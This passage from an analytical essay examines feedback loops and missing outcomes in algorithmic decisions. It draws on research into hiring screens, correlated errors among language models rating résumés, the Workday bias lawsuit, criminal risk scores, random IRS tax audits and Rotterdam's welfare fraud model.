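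Employers lose much less by exploring than lenders do. An unsuccessful interview takes only some staff time, and the employer learns the result within weeks instead of months or years.

### When the bonus does not help

The size of the bonus depends on how rare an applicant's features are, not on whether the estimate is correct. It can therefore help a group the company has seldom interviewed, but it does little for one the company has often interviewed and misjudged. If 1,000 of the 2,500 past interviewees in the earlier example had a certain feature, their bonus would be 0.05 and everyone else's 0.03. An estimate that put their chances 10 percentage points too low would easily outweigh that difference.

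Women made up a third of the applicants at this company, so the bonus for being women would help them little if the model had wrongly learned to mark them down. Li and colleagues mention a real example of this risk, a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that was widely criticised for penalising résumés containing the term "women", as in "captain of women's crew team".

A biased measure of success causes a different problem, which more data can't solve. Suppose that in each of two groups, 30 of every 100 interviewees would do the job well, but because of prejudice, managers hire 30 from the first group and only 15 from the second. A model that explores by interviewing people from both groups would correctly estimate that those in the second are half as likely to be hired. Each further interview would make this estimate more precise, and the model would favor the first group more consistently.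 Its bonus for uncertainty would also shrink, so the second group's initial gain would fade.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success depends on managers' judgement, and they present their results as an improvement by the company's own standards. They also had data on performance ratings and promotions for a small number of people who were hired. Both were more closely related to the models' scores than to the recruiters' preferences. This is some evidence that the models weren't just finding people who interview well, but managers also decide ratings and promotions, and neither exists for people who weren't hired.

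The company would learn more from exploration if it judged success by something managers don't control, such as sales or errors in finished work. But it could still learn only about people it hired, so it would have to hire some candidates whom managers would have rejected after the interview, which costs much more than an extra interview.

### Many employers, one vendor

Sarah Wysocki, the dismissed Washington teacher, could find work in a district that judged teachers differently. But when many employers buy their screening from the same vendor, a second employer is more likely to repeat the first one's mistake, and then the applicant never gets the job that could have shown the mistake.

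*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. On average, the vendor's models did not recommend 42 percent of applications, and employers typically rejected those without further consideration.

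For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model therefore measured how closely an applicant resembled the existing staff, and pymetrics could build it without knowing how any applicant had turned out. It also stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days, so playing the games while distracted could hurt someone's applications to every employer that used pymetrics during that period.

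Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 42 percent of applicants, these figures would be about 3 percent and 0.02 percent. This comparison is rough because some positions are more selective than others. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's rejection rate. They found that, whatever the number of applications, more people were rejected by every position they applied to than expected under that baseline.

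Bommasani and colleagues also applied their calculation to an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies that did not all use the same vendor. The number of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was close to what independent decisions would produce. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to screening by one vendor.

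However, the fictitious applicants in the earlier experiment were about equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten unconnected employers may all reject a weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they can't say how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. The comparison shows that outcomes were more alike under one vendor, but not how much the vendor contributed to the similarity.

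A simulation gives some evidence that these applicants might have succeeded by applying for other kinds of jobs. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results. But applicants don't know which jobs those are, and few can apply everywhere. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, people needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

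An audit that combines employers can miss disparities in individual positions. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of White applicants, a ratio of 0.9, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, about 11 percent failed the test for Black applicants. Those positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black people.

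Employers that share a vendor have a commercial reason to interview different people. If they all interview the highest scorers, they compete for the same few people, and some may hire none of them. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows in a theoretical model that employers and applicants together do much better when firms account for this competition than when each follows the scores. An employer that interviews lower scorers to avoid the competition would also learn how some of them perform.

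### Language models that read applications

Employers can now choose among many companies' general-purpose language models to rate résumés. This choice would restore some independence if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models from five companies on 60 résumés and 30 job descriptions. They rated some of the résumé-job pairs by hand and counted a model's rating as an error if it differed from theirs.

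The models' errors were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned). The correlation was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so an employer gains little independence by switching suppliers. More accurate models had more similar errors. The newest models tested date from 2024, and current ones may make even more similar errors if the pattern has continued.

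Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings. If a human rater misjudged a résumé, all the models that judged it correctly would appear to have made the same mistake. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where the right answer doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

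Kim and colleagues then simulated employers filling the same kind of job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent of applicants, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75 percent would get none. Using a variety of models therefore leaves far fewer people without an interview than using a single model, but still far more than independent decisions would.

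Some of those people may be unsuitable for the job, and fewer interviews don't necessarily mean fewer jobs. In another simulation, 30 employers each hired one of 60 applicants, so the same number of people found work whichever models the employers used. When all employers used one model, applicants who got offers tended to get several and ended up at employers they liked better. But the applicants human raters considered best were less likely to find a job than when employers used different models.

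Employers did best in this simulation when each used one of the most accurate recent models, even though those models made similar mistakes. An employer therefore has little reason to choose a less accurate model for variety, and its results do not show the harm to applicants whom all the models misjudge.

### The lawsuit against Workday

A lawsuit in California may decide whether a vendor can be liable for such rejections. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination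 claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

The dispute now concerns whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability that could include millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that it only supplies software, that each customer decides which features to switch on, and that the customers' recruiters decide whom to reject.

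Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. If so, that may be partly because applicants can see so little. Someone who gets an automatic rejection, or no answer, usually can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained for the case do not include it.

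Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it seems because the people who join such a lawsuit are mostly those whom employers rejected. The company points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The declarations would include rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection much more likely. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates for all applicants, including those who got the job.

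The plaintiffs may be able to make their case without showing that they would have been good at the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues note that a large enough difference in selection rates can trigger a discrimination investigation in the United States, although it does not prove that the employer broke the law. A court could therefore find that a screening system treated a group unfairly even if nobody knows which members of the group the employers should have hired. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027.

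## Whether criminal risk scores help cause reoffending

Employers rarely find out when they have wrongly rejected someone, but when a court wrongly rates someone as dangerous, O'Neil argues, the rating may come true. Her example is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire for prisoners from 1995. Its questions cover past convictions, but also first involvement with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. The answers earn points, and the total places the person in a low, medium or high risk group.

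According to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, at least 24 US states used the LSI-R, and judges in Idaho and Colorado used its scores to guide sentencing. O'Neil imagines an unemployed man from a poor neighbourhood who gets a high score and therefore a longer sentence. He spends more years among criminals and comes out with a record that makes it harder to find work. If he commits another crime, the model's prediction appears correct.

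The argument that risk scores help cause reoffending assumes that high scores lengthen custody, that custody makes people more likely to reoffend, and that new offences count as evidence that the model is accurate. The first premise fails in Rhode Island, which used the scores only to select prisoners for programmes meant to reduce reoffending. If those programmes worked, a high score there would make a prisoner less likely to reoffend. O'Neil also concedes that risk models tend to shorten the average sentence. This is consistent with her argument, which only requires people with high scores to serve longer than they otherwise would.

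### What judges do with a score

The most detailed evidence comes from Virginia, whose tool counted employment as well as criminal history. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what happened after courts across the state began using it in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. If a defendant scored below a cutoff meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter of defendants, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative to the usual prison or jail term, but judges could ignore the recommendation.

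In this scheme, a high score removed the defendant's chance of leniency but did not lengthen the usual sentence. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, traces this approach to Norval Morris, who argued that what offenders deserve sets an upper limit on punishment and that risk may count only below that limit. Even so, a defendant who is denied leniency spends more time in custody than one who receives it.

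Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just above and just below the cutoff, who posed almost the same risk. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The scores therefore affected custody, although judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency. After the tool came into use, sentences got longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower ones, while the overall use of custody stayed the same. This supports O'Neil's first premise, but the tool also kept some people out of custody.

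The score's influence soon faded. The difference at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. In a survey, 38 percent of Virginia judges said they relied primarily on their own experience, and one judge compared using the score to going to a psychic.

Judges also departed from the scores in ways that would have helped the man in O'Neil's example. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, they were more likely to be lenient with the unemployed, women and the young. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of custody by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed it strictly, the increase was 15 points. But in practice, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to be lenient with Black defendants with high scores than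 with white defendants with similar scores. In the courts where the scores seemed to matter most, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'.

In 2013 Virginia removed social and economic facts from its risk-scoring tool, much as O'Neil recommends. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending changed. Judges already paid little attention to the scores, so the same reform might matter more in a court that relied on them.

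Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, by 50, 100 or 300 percent. People just above one of its cutoffs got sentences 34 percent longer than people just below, yet sentences for rape fell overall. Asymmetric feedback may explain the overall fall. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that judges suffer more if they release someone who reoffends than if they lock up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may give a judge political cover for a lenient sentence that would otherwise seem too risky.

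Courts also use risk scores before trial to help decide whom to release. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that more than 60 percent of Americans live in places that use such tools. After New Jersey adopted one in 2017, pretrial detention fell by 67 percent. The researchers warn that wider reforms often accompany these tools, making it hard to tell how much the scores contributed.

### Whether custody leads to more crime

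About half of the people released from US prisons return within three years, according to Doleac's *Encouraging Desistance from Crime*. This doesn't show that prison causes crime, because judges tend to imprison the people most likely to reoffend anyway.

Researchers can separate the two explanations when courts assign cases to judges by chance. Suppose strict judges lock up 60 of every 100 defendants and lenient judges 50, and that 42 and 40 of them later reoffend. If the judges affect later crime only through custody, its effect is

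(0.42 − 0.40) / (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. This estimate applies to defendants whose custody depended on which judge they drew. It doesn't apply to those whom every judge would lock up or every judge would release.

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) applied this method to bail decisions about more than 420,000 defendants in two large US counties. Detention reduced the chance of rearrest before the case ended by 18.9 percentage points, since a person in jail can't commit crimes outside, but raised the chance of rearrest afterward by 12.1 points. It had no clear net effect on rearrest over two years.

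The same study supports O'Neil's account of how custody can harm people. Detained defendants were 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted, mostly because more of them pleaded guilty. Three to four years later, they were 9.4 points less likely to have a formal job. By then, the released defendants' employment advantage came entirely from people who had a job and no conviction, which fits O'Neil's point that a criminal record makes it harder to find work.

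Prison had the opposite effect in Norway, where *Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl and colleagues, 2020) found that it reduced the chance of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points. Part of the fall came after release, so keeping people locked up doesn't fully explain it. A simple comparison of people who did and didn't go to prison would have suggested that prison increased crime.

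The benefit was among people who had no job before prison, the group that O'Neil worries about. Their chance of reoffending fell by 43 percentage points, and their employment rate rose by 36 points within five years. For people who had been working, prison had no clear effect on crime but lowered employment by 30 points, mainly because they lost their jobs while imprisoned.

Bhuller and colleagues attribute the good results to job training, help with returning to society and low-security "open" prisons. American prisons have put more emphasis on punishment since the 1970s. But US studies also disagree with one another. Studies comparing judges found that prison increased later crime among adults in Texas and that juvenile detention in Chicago led to more imprisonment in adulthood, while two other US studies detected no effect. Some of the disagreement may arise because small samples and small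 differences between judges make the estimates unreliable.

Most research of this kind finds that prison after conviction has little effect on reoffending. Studies find reductions mainly where prisons emphasise rehabilitation, and increases mainly where they don't. They more consistently find that detention before trial leads to more crime after release. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, reanalysed the data from eight studies and found serious problems in seven. His best estimate is that somewhat less imprisonment in the United States would not change the amount of crime outside prison. Since prison prevents some crime while people are inside, this implies that it causes a similar amount after they are released.

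Virginia's results do not fit that pattern. Defendants just above the cutoff, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. The 8-point drop is surprisingly large, because being above the cutoff raised the chance of custody by only about 6 points. Even if all the additional prisoners would otherwise have reoffended, imprisoning them would explain only about 6 points of the drop. Longer sentences for people who would have gone to prison anyway may explain some of the rest, as may chance. The difference in new felony convictions was not statistically significant.

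O'Neil's second premise is mainly about longer sentences, but most of these studies compare some custody with none. Nagin, Cullen and Jonson's 2009 review, *Imprisonment and Reoffending*, concluded that prison had no effect or slightly increased reoffending compared with punishments outside prison. The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation (CJLF), an advocacy group, points out that the evidence on time served was much weaker. It adds that Charles Loeffler and Daniel Nagin's 2022 review also focused on whether people went to prison rather than how long they stayed.

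Even if custody increases crime, the amount of crime a risk score can add this way is limited by how much it increases custody. Suppose prison raised the chance of reoffending by 10 percentage points. A cutoff that raised the chance of prison by 6 points would then increase reoffending by 0.6 points, or 6 more reoffenders per 1,000 defendants near the cutoff. The effect would be larger in a court that followed its tool more closely.

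A score might also affect crime before anyone receives it. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which people anticipate how an algorithm will classify them and what penalty will follow. The crime rate then depends partly on the penalties, so a harsh response to a high score could deter crime and counteract O'Neil's loop. But this deterrence requires people to know how the tool will classify them. O'Neil writes that prison officials say little about the purpose of the LSI-R and that prisoners do not learn their scores.

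### How a new offence can confirm the score

Developers usually check a risk tool with a validation study, which tests whether released people with higher scores reoffend more often. Suppose a tool predicts that 50 percent of a high-risk group will reoffend, but only 40 percent would under ordinary sentences. If the tool leads to longer sentences and these raise reoffending to 50 percent, the prediction will look accurate in a validation study. If longer sentences instead reduce reoffending to 30 percent, the prediction will look too high, and retraining on the new data would lower the scores. Whether retraining strengthens or weakens the loop therefore depends on how custody affects reoffending.

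Virginia's sentencing commission developed its risk tool from a sample of 1,500 offenders, revised it after a pilot in six court circuits, and then kept the statewide version until 2013 rather than retraining it continuously. O'Neil's passage on the LSI-R gives no evidence that anyone refitted that tool using data on reoffending that its own scores had influenced.

The loop can also work without retraining, through a person's own record. Virginia's tool adds points for earlier convictions, recent arrests or confinement, and earlier prison terms. If a high score leads a judge to imprison someone who would otherwise have got probation, that prison term can raise the person's score in a later case. Pretrial detention can do the same by making a conviction more likely, as Dobbie and colleagues found in the two counties they studied. As with credit scores, the person's score can get worse even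 if their behaviour hasn't changed.

A single new offence is weak evidence that a high score was right. Among people in Virginia who did not go to jail or prison, reconviction was only about 14 percentage points more common in the riskiest tenth than in the safest. The scores explained less than 2 percent of the variation in who reoffended. Many people with high scores were not reconvicted, and some with low scores were.

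### Arrest as a stand-in for crime

Courts cannot observe every crime, so risk tools predict a recorded event such as an arrest or conviction. The measured reoffending rate depends heavily on which event is used. Within three years of sentencing, 33 to 40 percent of Virginia's nonviolent offenders faced a new felony charge, but only 12 to 16 percent had a new felony conviction. In most of the other cases, the prosecution dropped the charge or reduced it to a lesser offence.

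Counting only convictions misses crimes that nobody could prove, while counting arrests or charges includes people who did nothing wrong. Both measures also depend on where the police look, and some arrests can happen only because police were patrolling the area. O'Neil cites figures from New York, where Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 percent of the population but 40.6 percent of police stops. More than 90 percent of the people stopped were innocent.

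Suppose 30 percent of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but the police catch 60 percent of the offenders in the first group and 40 percent in the second. The rearrest rates will be 18 and 12 percent. A tool that predicts rearrest will rate the first group one and a half times as risky as the second, and a validation study that also uses rearrest will find the same difference. The unequal policing could become part of a feedback loop if high scores led to closer supervision after release, which led officers to detect more offences.

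A person's behavior can improve without lowering their recidivism, even when the records are accurate. Doleac notes that many criminologists distinguish recidivism, meaning any reoffending, from desistance, a decline in how often or how seriously a person offends. Someone who used to commit robberies and now occasionally shoplifts may still count as a failure in a study of recidivism.

### People who cannot reoffend

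Custody can also hide a wrong prediction, because a court can't see whether a detained person would have reoffended. Dobbie and Yang (2021) report in *The US Pretrial System* that 16 percent of felony defendants released in the 75 largest US counties in 2009 were rearrested within a year. But 38 percent of all felony defendants stayed in jail before trial, and we don't know what they would have done if released. Most of them were in jail because they hadn't paid bail, so whether a defendant's outcome is missing depends on money as well as risk.

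Developers of sentencing tools can leave prisoners out of the data or wait until after their release to measure reoffending. Leaving them out removes many of the people whom judges considered dangerous. If developers wait, the prisoners are older by the time they come out, and prison may have changed them.

It is worse to record missing outcomes as good ones. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study this mistake in medicine, where developers often treat patients who never had a test as healthy. The recorded label is then

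ỹ = y × t,

where y is the true condition and t is 1 for people who had the test and 0 for everyone else. The same formula describes crime records if y means that a person would reoffend when free and t means that the person was released.

Suppose two groups have 100 members each. In the first, half would reoffend if released, and judges release 20 people. In the second, 30 percent would reoffend, and judges release 80. If the people released are typical of their groups, 10 people in the first group and 24 in the second will reoffend. A model that counts everyone in custody as law-abiding will wrongly rate the first group as safer. In Virginia, for example, only 2 percent of sex offenders had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing, partly because many were still in prison.

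Chang and Wiens propose a method that estimates the missing labels and accounts for how likely each person was to be tested. It reduced bias between groups in simulations and in a test using hospital records. But the method can't learn about types of patients whom doctors never test, and a court has the same problem with types of defendants whom judges never release.

### Using lenient judges to test stricter decisions

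Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes by using differences in leniency between judges. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the people whom lenient judges released to test how well a model would choose additional people to detain.

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to each of two judges. The strict judge releases 800, and the police rearrest 144 of them. The lenient judge releases 900, and the police rearrest 180. A model then ranks the lenient judge's 900 releases by risk and hypothetically detains the 100 with the highest risk. Because all 900 were actually released, the records show how many of those 100 were rearrested. If 50 were, the remaining 800 account for 130 rearrests, 14 fewer than the strict judge's 800.

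The comparison can test whether a model would choose well among people a lenient judge released, but not whether it could safely release the 100 people even that judge detained. It also assumes that both judges are equally good at noticing danger signs missing from the data. If the lenient judge is unusually good at this, the 900 people released are safer than their records suggest, and some of the model's apparent success is due to the judge's skill.

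According to Stevenson and Doleac, a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. That result assumes judges would follow the algorithm and that preventing crime is their only aim. When a judge releases a risky 19-year-old, the simulation counts the release as a prediction error, but the judge may have known the risk and thought prison too harsh for someone so young. In the 2024 published version of their Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, which they attribute to judges having other aims.

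Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether Virginia's scores were informative about people whom judges often sent to prison. Another cutoff in the state's guidelines determined whether the worksheet recommended a prison term. They compared people on either side of it to estimate how much crime prison prevented among people with low, middling and high risk scores. The estimated risk was about 13 percentage points higher in the top third than in the bottom third. The scores therefore contained some information about these defendants too, though the judges may already have known it.

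Governments sometimes produce much more of this evidence by releasing many people at once. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for minor offences. The programme cut the total time people spent in detention by 43 percent. Missed court appearances rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. Many of the earlier detentions evidently prevented little crime.

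California got a less favourable result when it suspended bail for most offences during the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of people rearrested within 30 days rose by 8.2 percentage points from 14.6 percent, according to PPIC's *What Happened When California Suspended Bail during COVID?*. The order covered most felonies as well as minor offences, so the people it freed may have posed a greater risk than those in Kentucky. The increase was concentrated in the first six days after arrest, when some of these people would previously have been in jail. Both studies measured rearrests during the period when detention prevents crime, so they could miss a later benefit of release, such as the fall in rearrests that Dobbie and colleagues found after cases had ended.

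## What random selection reveals in tax audits and benefit checks

A tax agency or welfare office can test its suspicions by checking some people it has no reason to suspect. Courts can't do this as easily, and they rarely release defendants just to find out whether they would reoffend. An error in a tax return exists whether or not anyone looks for it, so a check can find it, whereas a refused loan has no outcome to observe. These checks take up staff time and can be unpleasant for honest people, but they supply labels that would otherwise be missing.

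### Two ways to misread past investigations

A fraud model is trained on earlier investigations, each labeled by whether the investigator found an error. If officials investigate the people it scores highest and add the results to the training data, its scores affect which cases it learns from next.

Most people have no label because officials have never checked them. It is a mistake to count them all as innocent, just as it would be to count untested patients as healthy. Suppose a city pays benefits to two groups of 1,000 people, and 5 percent of the payments in each group are wrong. The welfare office checks 200 people in the first group and finds 10 errors, then checks 40 in the second and finds 2. If it counts everyone else as innocent, the first group's error rate appears to be 1 percent and the second's 0.2 percent, even though the true rates are equal. If it then divides next year's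 240 checks in proportion to the errors it found, it will again check 200 people in the first group and 40 in the second, and the false difference will persist.

The remedy is to weight each checked case by one over its chance of being checked:

estimated error rate = (1/N) Σ yᵢ/pᵢ,

where N is the size of the group, yᵢ is 1 if the office found an error and 0 if it did not, pᵢ is the person's chance of a check, and the sum covers everyone the office checked. People in the first group had a 20 percent chance of a check, so each error counts 5 times and the 10 errors stand for 50. In the second group the chance was 4 percent, so each error counts 25 times and the 2 errors also stand for 50. Both estimates are now 5 percent. The correction for uneven police patrols rests on the same idea.

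Another mistake is to treat people whom officials checked on suspicion as typical of everyone. Suppose an office receives tips about 100 of its 1,000 recipients, and half of the tips are right. Of the other 900 recipients, 45 have an error, so the true error rate is 9.5 percent. If the office follows up only the tips, it finds errors in 50 percent of its cases. Weighting can't correct this figure, because the other 900 people had no chance of being checked. If the office also checks 100 of the 900 at random and finds 5 errors, each one represents 9 errors among the 900. The estimate is 50 + 5 × 9 = 95 errors, or 9.5 percent.

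The result is unreliable when some people have a very small chance of being checked, as Chang and Wiens point out. If the office checked only 9 of the 900, each would count 100 times, and a single error would add 10 percentage points to the estimate. The office also has to know each person's chance of being checked. It knows this in a lottery, but if caseworkers choose by instinct, it can only estimate the chances afterward.

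### The random audits behind American tax enforcement

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run such a lottery for years. Its National Research Program picks about 15,000 tax returns a year at random, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). The IRS first sorts taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim, then draws a sample from each class and weights the results to represent the whole country. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, while ordinary audits usually focus on a few issues.

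The IRS uses the random audits to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay, which one official estimate put at $441 billion. It also uses them to train a scoring system that helps select returns for ordinary audits. The system isn't trained on the results of ordinary audits, so its own selections can't bias its training data. Critics complain that random audits burden honest taxpayers, and the number of these audits has been falling.

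Random audits can also show whether the IRS is auditing the right taxpayers. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the agency had recently been auditing the lowest earners at the same rate as the highest. In the random sample, people with higher incomes understated their tax more often, and auditors found the largest sums in the top tenth by income. Ordinary audits alone could not have established this, because the IRS chose those returns for their apparent risk. But even random audits can miss well-hidden evasion, such as through offshore accounts, so the figures for the richest taxpayers may be too low.

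### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) made the most important use of the random audits to study biased selection. They analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods and calculated a range for the racial difference in audit rates. They checked their assumptions against a smaller set of taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in other official records.

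The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a difference of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54 percent. Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low incomes. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because even among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited.

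To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to measure how much tax people had underreported, including people the IRS would not normally have audited. Black claimants had higher audit rates than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts, so the size of their errors did not explain the gap.

The researchers then built their own selection models. Those designed to find the largest overpayments of credits selected Black claimants more often than others, while those designed to find the largest total of underreported tax selected them less often. The IRS has said publicly that its main programme for auditing these claimants targets overpaid credits.

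What a model is built to predict can change who gets audited. Suppose a family wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits, while a self-employed person hides income, receiving $2,000 too much in credits and avoiding $6,000 in tax. A model that predicts overpaid credits ranks the family first, but one that predicts overpaid credits plus unpaid tax ranks the self-employed person first, with a total of $8,000. Among actual claimants, those with the largest total errors tended to have hidden business income and were disproportionately not Black. Returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on which children a taxpayer can claim.

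The evidence therefore suggests that a policy choice, rather than a feedback loop, is a main cause of the gap. Unbiased training data would not have removed it, because a model that accurately predicts overpaid credits will still rank the family first. But the choice of objective does not explain the whole gap, which was larger than the differences in overpaid credits would justify. Elzayn and colleagues suspect that some of the available information, such as child custody records, predicts errors less well for Black claimants.

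The IRS has practical reasons for its existing approach. It conducts about 70 percent of its audits by mail, which is cheap and works well for questions about a child's eligibility. Checking business income takes more work. In the researchers' simulations, targeting total underreporting while auditing the same number of claimants made each audit cost more but uncovered more unpaid tax.

Audits by mail also produce doubtful labels. If a taxpayer doesn't answer in time, the IRS generally rejects the claim. Some people with low incomes struggle to understand the letter or find the right documents, so an office that trained a model on these outcomes could mistake an unanswered letter for a false claim.

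The IRS cooperated with this research, and one of the researchers worked there. Henderson and colleagues, who also worked with the agency, reported that the IRS was using their results and related studies to improve how it selects audits.

### Collecting money and measuring everyone at once

The IRS runs its random audits separately from those meant to recover money. Henderson and colleagues asked whether one set of audits could both recover money and estimate errors in the whole population. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. It can guarantee audits for a few returns with the highest predictions. It then sorts the rest into groups by predicted risk, gives riskier groups a greater chance of selection, and chooses returns at random within each group. Every return has a known chance of an audit, so the agency can weight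 the results to make that estimate. It can also change one setting to put more audits into the riskiest group or spread them more evenly.

Suppose 1,000 low-risk returns each hide $100, 300 medium-risk returns each hide $1,000 and 100 high-risk returns each hide $5,000. The agency audits 10 low-risk, 30 medium-risk and 60 high-risk returns. It finds $331,000, compared with $500,000 if it audited only the 100 high-risk returns and about $64,000 if it chose 100 returns at random. The average among the audited returns is $3,310, about five times the average for all returns. But if the agency counts each low-risk audit 100 times, each medium-risk audit 10 times and each high-risk audit one and two-thirds times, it gets the correct total of $900,000.

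Henderson and colleagues tested the method on records of random audits from 2006 to 2014. Each selection method could select 600 returns a year, and the researchers repeated the test 20 times with different samples. In the table, the average error is how far a method's estimates of underreporting were from the truth on average, and the spread is how much those estimates varied between repetitions.

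| How the method chose audits | Unpaid tax found | Average error | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions, with some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 1 | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
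| Adaptive Bin Sampling, version 2 | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Version 1 of the new method found about 5 percent less revenue than the method that followed the highest predictions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The new method's main drawback was imprecision. An agency makes only one estimate a year, and with a spread of 31 percent, that estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. In a single year, the biased estimate from the highest predictions would typically be closer to the truth.

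Henderson and colleagues still prefer the unbiased method, partly because government policy calls for unbiased estimates. Its errors also tend to cancel out over several years, while a bias can persist. With 15,000 audits a year instead of 600, the spread should be roughly a fifth as large.

Auditing the returns with the highest predictions found the most money, and the agency did not get stuck the way a lender can when it keeps refusing a good group. This may be because the predictions were so imprecise that the agency ended up auditing many different kinds of returns. It also started with two years of entirely random audits, and every return it could choose came from a random sample. An agency without these advantages might do worse.

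Adding a bonus for uncertainty, as in the hiring study, worked less well here. It sent more audits to people with high incomes without finding more money. The errors on those people's tax returns vary widely and are hard to predict, and the method couldn't distinguish this variation from uncertainty that more audits would reduce.

### Rotterdam's model and the people it had already checked

In 2017, Rotterdam began using a model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments. Each year, the city selected the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average. Some only had to show documents, but others received home visits or lost their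 benefits.

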